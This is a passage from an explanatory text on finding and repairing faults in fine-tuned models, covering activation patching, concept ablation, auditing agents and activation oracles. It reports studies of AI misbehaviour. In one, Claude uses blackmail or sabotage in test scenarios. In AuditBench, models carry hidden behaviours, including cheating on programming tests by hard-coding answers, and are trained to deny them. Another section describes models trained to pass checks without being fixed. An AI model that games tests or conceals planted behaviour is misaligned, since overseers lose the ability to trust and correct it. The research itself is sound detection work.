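| DAIA | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

DAIA was the most accurate in every column, but it beat always giving the most common answer by at most 8 percentage points. For Gemma in new categories, the lead was less than 1 point, and DAIA scored below random guessing on a measure that weights all three answers equally. The ordinary introspection adapter did worse than always giving the most common answer in three of the four columns. On models it had already seen, the simple probe did better on average than either adapter in new categories.

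These results are much weaker than those for planted behaviours, perhaps partly for the same reason as with the activation difference lens. A planted behaviour is usually the main thing the fine-tuning data has in common, whereas a slight loss of caution about fraud may be a small by-product of training on something else. Judging the direction of a small change is also harder in some ways than naming an obvious habit.

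Yoshida and colleagues point out that an adapter, unlike a probe, can also describe in sentences what changed. They had models write reports on how their handling of each category had changed. A language model then compared these with reference reports based on the actual answers. Both adapters did much better than the fine-tuned models without one, and DAIA did best, although all scores were lower for new categories.

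Developers can test for changes in a category they can name without relying on the model's own account. To find out whether training made a customer-support assistant more willing to help with fraud, they can give both checkpoints the same fraud-related requests and compare the answers. A self-report would be most valuable for a change that no existing test covers. The new categories are closest to that case, and DAIA was least accurate on them.

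## Confirming a suspected fault and repairing the model

Attributions, clusters, average activation differences and self-reports can lead the developers to suspect a fault, but the suspicion is only a hypothesis about what causes the model's behaviour. To test it, the developers have to change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same and check whether the output changes.

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, describe a web tool that lets people do this for image models. Users look at a prediction, review which internal features have the highest attributions, form a hypothesis and then test it by rescaling a feature's activation a:

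a′ = a(1 + m)

Setting m to −1 switches the feature off, and setting it to 1 doubles it. In one case, a medical model misclassified a picture of a melanoma because someone had written the word "regular" across it. The feature with the highest attribution responded to text, and switching it off restored the correct answer.

Eight machine-learning practitioners tried the tool on two known faults in CLIP. All of them corrected the model's answers, sometimes without identifying the fault or the feature responsible. A corrected answer on one picture is therefore weak evidence that an explanation of the fault is right. Participants also pointed out that a correction could have side effects elsewhere and might not work on other pictures.

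### Adding or removing the suspected feature

The simplest test changes the input and needs no access to the model's parameters. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used it to make sure that their planted shortcuts had worked. In one experiment, they trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, after adding a hospital tag to every training picture of a child before puberty. They then measured each network's spurious score:

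score = P(the model puts x with the tag in the tagged class | it puts x without the tag in another class)

Suppose a network puts 200 untagged X-rays in age classes other than pre-puberty. The developers add the tag to all 200, and the network now puts 180 of them in the pre-puberty class, so its score is 180/200 = 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for any of their signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

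The score excludes X-rays that the network already puts in the tagged class, because they cannot switch to it. If there were 100 of these and the developers included them, a network that ignored the tag would score 100/300, or 0.33, instead of 0. The score also counts only switches to the tagged class, because a tag that merely confused the network would probably scatter its answers over several classes. The peafowl test in the previous section relied on the same reasoning.

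With 200 X-rays, a score of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.85 to 0.93, so this sample barely places the network above the upper limit. The two limits were meant to produce clear examples for an experiment. A score of 0.4 falls between them, but no hospital should accept a network that a tag can sway in 40% of cases.

The developers of the comment classifier can insert "Muslim" into harmless comments that the classifier passes, for example changing "my neighbour" to "my Muslim neighbour", and count how many it then flags. They should also insert an unrelated word, such as "tall", in the same place, since any edit can change a classifier's output. If the classifier flags 14% of the comments with "Muslim" and 2% with "tall", the group name accounts for about 12 percentage points.

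Removing a feature and adding it test different things. In the small classifier from the second section, deleting the group name from a comment that also contains an insult lowers the probability of abuse from 99.99% to 88%. The verdict stays the same, so a developer who counts only changed verdicts would miss this drop. Adding the group name to a harmless comment raises the probability from 50% to 95%. The developers should run both tests and record probabilities as well as verdicts, because their claim about harmless comments allowed a change of less than 3 points.

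### Exchanging activations between the two models

An input test can confirm that a group name changes the verdict, but it cannot show where in the network fine-tuning produced this effect. For that, the developers can use activation patching, as in the medical-advice experiment, and copy the activations at one place from one model into the other on the same input. They should do this in both directions, since the two results together say more than either alone:

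| Fine-tuned activations in the reference model | Reference activations in the fine-tuned model | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour appears | Behaviour disappears | The behaviour depends on this place |
| Behaviour appears | Behaviour remains | This place is enough, but so is another |
| Behaviour does not appear | Behaviour disappears | This place matters only together with another change |
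| Behaviour does not appear | Behaviour remains | The behaviour arises elsewhere |

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, did this for three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned separately on 12 tasks. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for every token in a cache, which it uses to write the answer. Exchanging the caches in effect has one model read the prompt and the other write the answer.

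Habits such as replying in German mostly transferred with the cache. The reference model adopted them when it received the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model lost them when it received the reference model's. Skills such as extracting data from text generally did not transfer, so they seem to depend on the changed parameters while the model generates its reply.

For most habits, the largest shifts came from patching a few positions, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) and the markers just before the answer. These tokens were the same in every training example. Patching the activations for the user's words usually changed little, so a developer who looks for a fault only there could miss it.

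The pattern may depend on the fine-tuning method. Loos and Eberle trained a small set of extra parameters at one learning rate. When they used higher rates or changed all the parameters, the fine-tuned models seemed to rely less on the cache.

#### Controls

Patching can stop a behaviour simply by breaking the model. When Loos and Eberle put the reference model's cache into models fine-tuned to convert sentences into structured commands, and kept replacing it during the answer, 17% to 41% of answers ended in repetition loops. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) lists further risks: the copied activations may form a combination that never occurs naturally, they may activate a pathway the model does not normally use, or the chosen measure may be poor.

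Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, used two controls in a layer-by-layer comparison of a small Llama model before and after training as an assistant. The first tested the code by replacing a layer's activations with the model's own, which should change nothing. The second inserted random activations to measure the effect of disruption alone. Developers should add a third control by patching places that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis, such as other layers or tokens. If patching them has the same effect, the result doesn't support the hypothesis.

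Chaudhury measured how much more likely the answer people preferred was than the one they rejected under each model, and used patching to locate most of the effect in the middle layers, particularly layer 8. But in a follow-up regression, a larger activation difference at layer 8 was associated with a smaller gain, so the regression does little to support the patching result. The study also covers only one base model and 80 pairs of answers.

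#### Partial effects

Often the behaviour transfers only in part. The developers can express this as a share of the change due to fine-tuning:

share = (patched − reference) / (fine-tuned − reference)

One of Loos and Eberle's models, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers to 7.2% of test questions. The reference model gave no misaligned answers on its own, but it gave 4.8% when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, which is two thirds of the fine-tuned model's rate.

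A partial effect shows that the patched place contributes, and that something outside it also matters or the patch did some damage. A share of two thirds does not mean that two thirds of the cause lies in the cache, because the shares of different places need not add up to 100%. If a behaviour appears only when two places have both changed, patching either one alone into the reference model gives a share of 0%, although both are necessary. If either change is enough, each patch gives 100%, and the shares add up to 200%.

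A near-zero effect from patching one part of a layer can rule out that part as the suspected cause, but not the rest of the layer. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) first patched a single plane in a layer's latent space from a fine-tuned model into its reference model, which raised accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching the main directions in which the two models differed instead raised it to 73.0%. Much of the improvement was therefore in that layer, but outside the first plane.

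Even a large effect doesn't identify the parameters that fine-tuning changed. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that activation patching finds where information takes effect, but an earlier layer may have produced that information, as in the medical-advice experiment.

### Automating the search and the tests

Two studies from 2026 automate both the search for explanations and the tests. Karvonen and colleagues, whose negative result about activation-reading tools came up earlier, built a system called CHIVE that investigates unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. It works in four steps:

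1. Run a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts.
2. Have another language model read the answers and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, rerun the model 30 times after each edit and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a judge rate how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function randomNum(max, min). The function adds its second argument to a random number, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the arguments to a and b, the error occurred in 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had evidently caused it.

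An investigation cost about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Many of the agent's written explanations were probably incomplete, so instead of treating them as correct, the researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points.

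They used 1,294 such claims about Gemma to score the tools. An AI agent estimated how likely each claim was to be true, and the score was the chance that a true claim received a higher estimate than a false one. The agent scored 0.814 with only the conversation, and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one of three activation-reading tools. For one of the tools, the researchers found descriptions stating that the edited feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims they examined.

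The tool's descriptions can mislead. In one example, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel's goals, but the prompt didn't specify which channel, and Gemma used "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The agent had wrongly concluded that Gemma picked a famous name, because the tool's descriptions at that point mentioned famous streamers.

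CHIVE starts from an observed behaviour. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) look for differences between a reference model and a changed version of it. They group a large set of prompts by topic and have both models answer them. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.

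A judge model then receives the hypothesis and an answer to a new prompt, without being told which model wrote the answer, and scores which model's described behaviour the answer fits better. The hypothesis passes if the scores reliably distinguish the two models' answers. Because the researchers test many hypotheses at once, they use a correction that keeps the expected share of passing hypotheses that are false at or below 5%.

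They first tested the method on 36 personas, which they gave to a model through an added instruction. In all four runs for every persona, at least one hypothesis from an unrelated group of prompts described it correctly. An instruction probably has a stronger and more uniform effect than most fine-tuning, so this was a fairly easy test. They then examined three real changes, with these average numbers of validated hypotheses:

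| Change to the model | Prompts about attitudes, of 135 | Prompts about people and groups, of 50 | Prompts about misconceptions, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The model with ten edited facts often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union. At least one of the edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. A conventional test comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on the attitude prompts had found almost no change. The model that was supposed to forget Harry Potter more often left answers about other subjects blank or got them wrong. This effect was mild. The judge put the two models' answers in the right order only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

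A hypothesis can be validated because it helps the judge tell the models apart, even if part of it is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that a car-maintenance assistant has become more formal and more willing to recommend unsafe repairs. It could pass on formality alone, so the developers should split it into two claims and test the second on questions about repairs. The zero in the table also depends on the prompts, since the same model showed side effects on another set of prompts.

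### Changing the training data

Once the developers have confirmed a fault, the most direct repair is to change the training data that caused it. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 training comments that mention Muslims are abusive, compared with 20% of the other comments. To bring the 70% rate down to 20%, the developers need 700/0.2 = 3,500 such comments in total, so they have to add 2,500 harmless ones.

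The developers could instead delete abusive comments, but that would leave the classifier fewer examples of real abuse against Muslims to learn from. The added comments should come from many sources. If a language model writes them all in the same polite style, the classifier may learn that style as a new shortcut. Balancing one word doesn't balance its combinations with other words, so the developers have to repeat the input tests after training.

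This repair requires developers to know what the extra examples should look like. If they know only which features the model should ignore, or which concept it should not learn, they can change the training procedure instead.

### Penalising attributions on forbidden features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty for relying on features that people have marked as irrelevant. Their loss is

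L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term rewards correct answers. In it, yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of that class. In the second term, Aₙ_d is 1 if someone marked feature d of example n as irrelevant, so a large gradient for that feature raises the loss. The third term keeps the parameters θ small.

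For a classifier with two classes and a linear score, the gradient in the second term is w(1 − 2p), where w is the weight of the marked feature and p is the predicted probability of abuse. If a group name has a weight of 3 and p is 0.9, the gradient is −2.4 and its square is 5.76. With a weight of 0.5 and the same p, the square is 0.16. At p = 0.5 the penalty is zero for any weight, because the gradients for the two classes cancel.

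Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch depended on the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. Without the penalty, accuracy was 99.6% in training but 55% in the test. With the patches marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

The developers can't choose λ₁ by its effect on ordinary validation data, which contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. If λ₁ is much too large, the network stops learning the task. They also describe a version for developers who don't know the shortcut. The developers train one network, mark the features with the largest gradients as forbidden, train another network and repeat. An expert then chooses among networks that reach similar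 accuracy by relying on different features. On the digits, the second network already avoided the patch.

The penalty works less well on real medical images. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays. The training data linked an enlarged heart with the hospital where the X-ray was taken in one experiment, and pneumonia with the direction from which it was taken in the other. The test data reversed both links.

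The researchers marked the relevant region of each picture and compared several repairs. GradMask also penalises gradients outside the region. ActDiff works in latent space: it scrambles the pixels outside the region and penalises any difference between the activations for the scrambled and the original picture. The table gives the chance that a network scores a sick patient above a healthy one, followed by the overlap of its integrated-gradients map with the marked region:

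| Training | Hospital: ranking | Hospital: overlap | Direction: ranking | Direction: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

Ross and colleagues' penalty did not help in either experiment. ActDiff improved results the most in the second, yet its maps overlapped less with the relevant region than before. A shortcut such as overall contrast can lie inside that region, where none of these penalties prevents the network from using it. When the training data contained no false link, ActDiff made the networks much worse, lowering the ranking score for enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.63. Developers should therefore confirm the fault before they try to repair it, and judge the repair by changes in the outputs rather than by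 better-looking maps.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Researchers introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 for cases in which developers cannot supply better data. They look for directions in latent space that represent unwanted concepts, using principal component analysis or sparse autoencoders on the training data or on the model's answers to general prompts. A person reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and decides which directions to remove. During fine-tuning, the procedure takes the part along each chosen direction v, of length 1, out of the activations h:

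h′ = h − (h · v)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), removing the component of h along v gives h′ = (3, 0). Fine-tuning then cannot reduce the model's errors by using the direction v. After training, the model runs without this removal.

The researchers tested CAFT on two models fine-tuned on insecure code. Such fine-tuning normally also makes the models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some of the directions they removed responded to texts about crime, violence or secrets. When they used principal component analysis to find the directions, misaligned answers became 18 times rarer in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 6 times rarer in a Mistral model with 24 billion. Both models still learned to write insecure code. Models trained on less code instead were much more misaligned at the same rate of insecure code. Removing random directions also helped less than CAFT.

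Other tasks had a shortcut in every training example. In one, a model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but a stereotype about a profession always matched the correct answer. On test data that reversed the shortcut, CAFT raised accuracy in some tasks from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Sparse autoencoders worked better than principal component analysis on these tasks.

CAFT failed on a task that required the model to tell questions about verb agreement from questions about pronouns, because the researchers could not find separate directions for such similar concepts. A model may also represent a concept partly in other directions and learn it anyway. The researchers expect that examples of good behaviour, where developers have them, would work better than CAFT against emergent misalignment.

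### When a model has been trained to pass a check

When developers use a check to guide a repair, that check becomes less reliable evidence that the repair worked. If they penalise gradients on group names, for example, those gradients will be small after training whether or not the classifier has stopped using the names. Similarly, a classifier can pass a behavioural test without being fixed if its training included examples that closely resemble the test.

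A calculation with assumed numbers shows the effect. Suppose half of all candidate models have a fault, and a check passes 95% of the sound models and 20% of the faulty ones. After a pass, the probability of a fault is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Now suppose that training on the check reduces the share of faulty models to 40%, but 90% of those still faulty pass, along with 99% of the sound ones. After a pass, the probability of a fault is

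(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.99) ≈ 38%

The training has made a fault less common, but a model that passes is more than twice as likely to have one as before.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports this problem in Anthropic's own training. In a test using fictional situations where Claude could reach a goal by blackmail or sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate to 15%, or to about 3% when the training answers also gave ethical reasons. But training on situations like those in the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. The researchers conclude that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

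They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These conversations were quite different from the test, where the AI itself has to act. About 3 million tokens of them lowered the rate as much as 85 million tokens of test-like situations had. The resulting model also did better on a separate alignment assessment.

Only the separate audits revealed the difference between the two repairs, which supports keeping some checks out of training. It is less clear why the advice data worked better. Claude had also rewritten the draft answers in these conversations to follow Anthropic's principles more closely, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Making the training data different from the test may therefore do little by itself.

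Before they start the repair, the developers of the comment classifier might set aside comments about four groups for the final check and use comments about four others to adjust the data and the penalty. If the repair penalises gradients, they should insert and remove group names in the final check and count how many verdicts change. The final comments should also come from different threads and authors, so that the classifier cannot pass by recognising text it has seen.

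A check used to choose between repairs also stops being an independent test of the chosen repair, even if its data never enter training. Suppose 20 repaired classifiers all have a true spurious score of 10%, and the developers measure each on a different sample of 100 comments. The lowest of the 20 scores will be about 5% on average, purely by chance. If the developers pick that classifier, they have to measure it again on comments that played no part in the choice.

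## How often these checks find faults nobody suspected

Developers can confirm a fault only after they suspect it. In most tests so far, researchers knew where to look because they had planted the fault. The developers of the comment classifier need an explanation that would make them suspect group names in the first place.

### Wolves and huskies

The best-known success comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The researchers showed ten of these predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the other two mislabelled a husky in snow as a wolf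 and a wolf without snow as a husky.

The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, first after seeing only its answers, then after also seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

The explanations clearly helped, but this fault was easy to find. Snow is easy to see and name, and 12 students had thought of it before they saw any explanation, probably because of the two mistakes. The students never judged a reliable classifier, so the study can't show whether explanations would have made them distrust that too.

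### Known faults, unknown faults and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations on both faulty and sound networks, which classified hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs. They planted three kinds of shortcut: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. They used the spurious score from the previous section to confirm which networks relied on a shortcut.

Three measures score the visual similarity of attribution maps, with 1 meaning identical. The researchers regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

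- **Known fault:** They give the faulty network a picture with the shortcut and compare its map with an ideal one that highlights only the shortcut. A high value is good.
- **Unknown fault:** They give both networks a picture without the shortcut and compare the two maps. This represents a user who doesn't know the shortcut and so has no reason to look for pictures that contain it. A high value is bad, because the faulty network then looks like the sound one.
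- **False alarm:** They give both networks a picture with the shortcut and compare the two maps. A high value is bad, because the sound network then seems to use the shortcut too. A variant compares the sound network's map with the ideal one.

The results for the tag were as follows, with guided backpropagation shortened to "guided":

| Measure | Hands, gradients | Hands, integrated gradients | Hands, guided | Dogs, gradients | Dogs, integrated gradients | Dogs, guided |
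|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Unknown fault | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The faulty networks' maps highlighted the tag, but so did the maps of networks that ignored it. For dogs, plain gradients from a network without the fault resembled the ideal map slightly more (0.76) than those from a faulty network (0.71). Someone who saw only one of these maps could not have told whether it came from a faulty network.

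The values for unknown faults are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps did not reveal the tag when users had no pictures containing it. But on their own scale, plain and integrated gradients differed considerably between the two networks. That difference is little help to a developer with only one network, and two sound networks might differ just as much.

The stripes gave similar results. The researchers had trouble detecting the blur with every attribution method, even when they knew what to look for. An attribution map can show that a network used the background, but not that it responded to the background's blur.

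TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps, but it missed the blur. When the researchers tested only other concepts, the scores for faulty and sound networks did not differ reliably. Rankings of influential training examples also depended on starting from the right picture. For a picture with the shortcut, a faulty network's list contained more training pictures with the same shortcut. Those pictures all belonged to one class, so a user who checked only whether the examples matched the answer might have felt reassured.

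### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw explanations from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, and others saw TCAV scores or influential training examples. A control group saw only the classifier's answers. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. The median ratings were:

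| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no type of explanation led people to reject the faulty classifier, since 3 is the middle of the scale. When people were warned which shortcuts were possible, only TCAV led them to reject it, and the other explanations were still not useful.

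Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty classifier a median rating one point lower than they gave the sound one, while the control group's median was the same for both. The explanations may have made people hesitate, but probably not enough to stop a release.

### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticised these measures and gave a partial reply. They made ideal heatmaps for a simple task and compared them with noise. On the measure for unknown faults, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996, although noise contains no information about the network.

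Instead of measuring similarity, they trained a classifier to look at an explanation and decide whether it came from a faulty network. If the explanations contain no usable information, its accuracy should be about 50%. For each of three shortcuts (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple shapes. The classifier learned from 70 networks of each kind, and they tested it on the other 30. Its accuracy was:

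| Explanation | First set of pictures | Second set of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential examples | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

With integrated gradients on the second set, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for pictures that lacked the shortcut and belonged to a class unrelated to it. People could see nothing unusual in the maps for these pictures.

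The maps therefore contained evidence of the fault, but the classifier could detect it only because it was trained on 140 labelled networks, half of which had that same shortcut. Developers who do not suspect a fault have no such examples. They could plant many different shortcuts, train a detector on all but one, and test it on the one they left out. If it passed, it might also flag faults that nobody planted, but it would not identify what they were.

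### What practitioners say

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, interviewed five practitioners with three to eight years of experience in machine learning. All five gave strong reasons for using local explanations on image networks, mainly to judge whether a network would work on new kinds of pictures. But they described the search for faults as exhausting. One worked on a classifier with more than 4,000 classes and could examine only a few major ones. Another usually looked only at pictures the network had got wrong, and often not all of those.

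That habit makes shortcuts harder to find, because a network that relies on one often gives the right answer. A third practitioner found it difficult to check the maps for correct answers. They said that judging a network by selected maps was often "cherry picking", since nobody could tell whether the maps showed a real pattern. Several practitioners doubted that they had found every important fault. Even an obviously unreasonable map did not always help, because the team couldn't tell from it what to change.

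Five interviews can't show how common these problems are. But the practitioners' doubts fit the earlier calculations, which showed that ten clean explanations could not rule out a fault affecting a quarter of all inputs.

To reduce the work, Sun and colleagues built a tool that groups pictures by the objects the network focuses on and lists the most frequent objects. A developer of a dog classifier could see "ball" on the list without having suspected that the network focused on balls. But the list depends on an object detector that recognises 80 types of object, so it would not include a hospital tag or a blurred background.

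### An AI auditor and 56 language models

In language models, an AI agent can do much of the searching. To measure how well this works, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One version always flattered the user, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. For each behaviour, they trained the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained it not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

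The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if another language model judged that one of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts per model in each configuration. Some of the average success rates were:

| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
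|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Best tool that generates varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Two other tools that generate varied prompts | 53.2% and 51.6% |
| The same prompting methods, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and returned all the answers to the agent, without looking inside the model being tested. Their advantage came mainly from models trained on documents, where the best tool reached over 80%.

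Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same milder training, success was about 34% with or without these tools. With the stronger training, the tools lowered success by an average of 3.5 percentage points on models that had learned from documents and 3.8 on models that had learned from demonstrations. The last group was the hardest, and no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat there by more than 2.1 points.

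The results may slightly overstate how well the tools work, because the researchers developed the tools on 12 of the models with the milder training and included those models in the results. The agent was also told that every model had a planted behaviour. Since the benchmark contains no models without one, it can't measure how often an auditor would report a fault that doesn't exist.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether repeating the audit would help. If every attempt had an independent 35.5% chance, five attempts would find the behaviour with a probability of

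1 − (1 − 0.355)⁵ ≈ 89%

Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but it identified a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. In one model, it recognised opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. Repeating the same kind of audit would add little when looking for concern about animal welfare and would often miss opposition to AI regulation.

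### Why useful evidence does not always lead to a correct guess

Some tools produced accurate clues but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify several reasons for it.

The agent often hardly used the tool. It never tried one of the prompting methods in two thirds of the attempts that offered it. A second model that wrote varied prompts could reliably find certain behaviours with the same method, but the agent working alone found them in only about 15% of attempts.

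Other tools distracted the agent from better strategies. Agents that read summaries of automated test conversations asked the model roughly a third as many questions of their own as agents without the summaries. Half of the agents with summaries used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

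The agent also had trouble turning correct evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing programs that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder detected features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. It never checked whether the model's programs worked on other inputs. The developers of the comment classifier could make a similar mistake if they noticed a feature for religion and asked the classifier's moderators about religious disputes, instead of adding "Muslim" to harmless comments to see whether the classifier's output changed.

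In the best cases, the agent used a clue to choose its next test. In one model that opposed AI regulation, the autoencoder detected features related to regulation and criticism of government. The agent then asked about specific AI laws and compared the answers with the model's views on other regulation. It found the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1 without the autoencoder. Two of the tools that generate varied prompts reached 15 of 16.

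### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model before fine-tuning. They write a question with one placeholder for each list of activations they want to ask about. As the copy processes the question, they change its own activations h at each placeholder by adding the other model's activations v, rescaled to the same length:

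h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 2), the calculation rescales it to (0, 5) and adds it to h, which gives (3, 9). The rescaling lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes.

They trained the oracle on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting nearby words. None of these examples included activations from a fine-tuned model. They then applied the oracle to 20 fine-tuned models that gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

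On *AuditBench*, the agent found 8 of the 14 behaviours more often with activation oracles than with chat alone, which made the oracles one of the two strongest tools that work on activations. In one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent with an oracle succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts.

The answers are hard to trust, however. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that they were often too vague to test, and that requests for specifics produced confident but made-up details. An oracle can also appear to succeed by reconstructing the text near the activations. For example, an answer that a comment's activations represented religion could reflect only the word "Muslim" in the comment, which the developers could have read for themselves.

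Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some poor results came from the way researchers had scored the answers. On a test for flattery, an oracle got only half the answers right because it nearly always output "No". But 83% of the time, it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a flattering text than for a non-flattering one. The researchers also improved the training data, and the new oracles gave fewer vague or invented answers.

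Asking the same question repeatedly can filter out many errors. On the secret-word test, an oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if it came up at least eight times. This left answers in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of them were right. Developers would have no answer for the other 80.6% of cases.

Oracles also do better when the auditor already has a list of possible answers. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. Scoring each word on such a list was more accurate than the other methods for all four oracles, and it best separated right answers from wrong ones. But when a fault is unexpected, the right answer may not be on the list.

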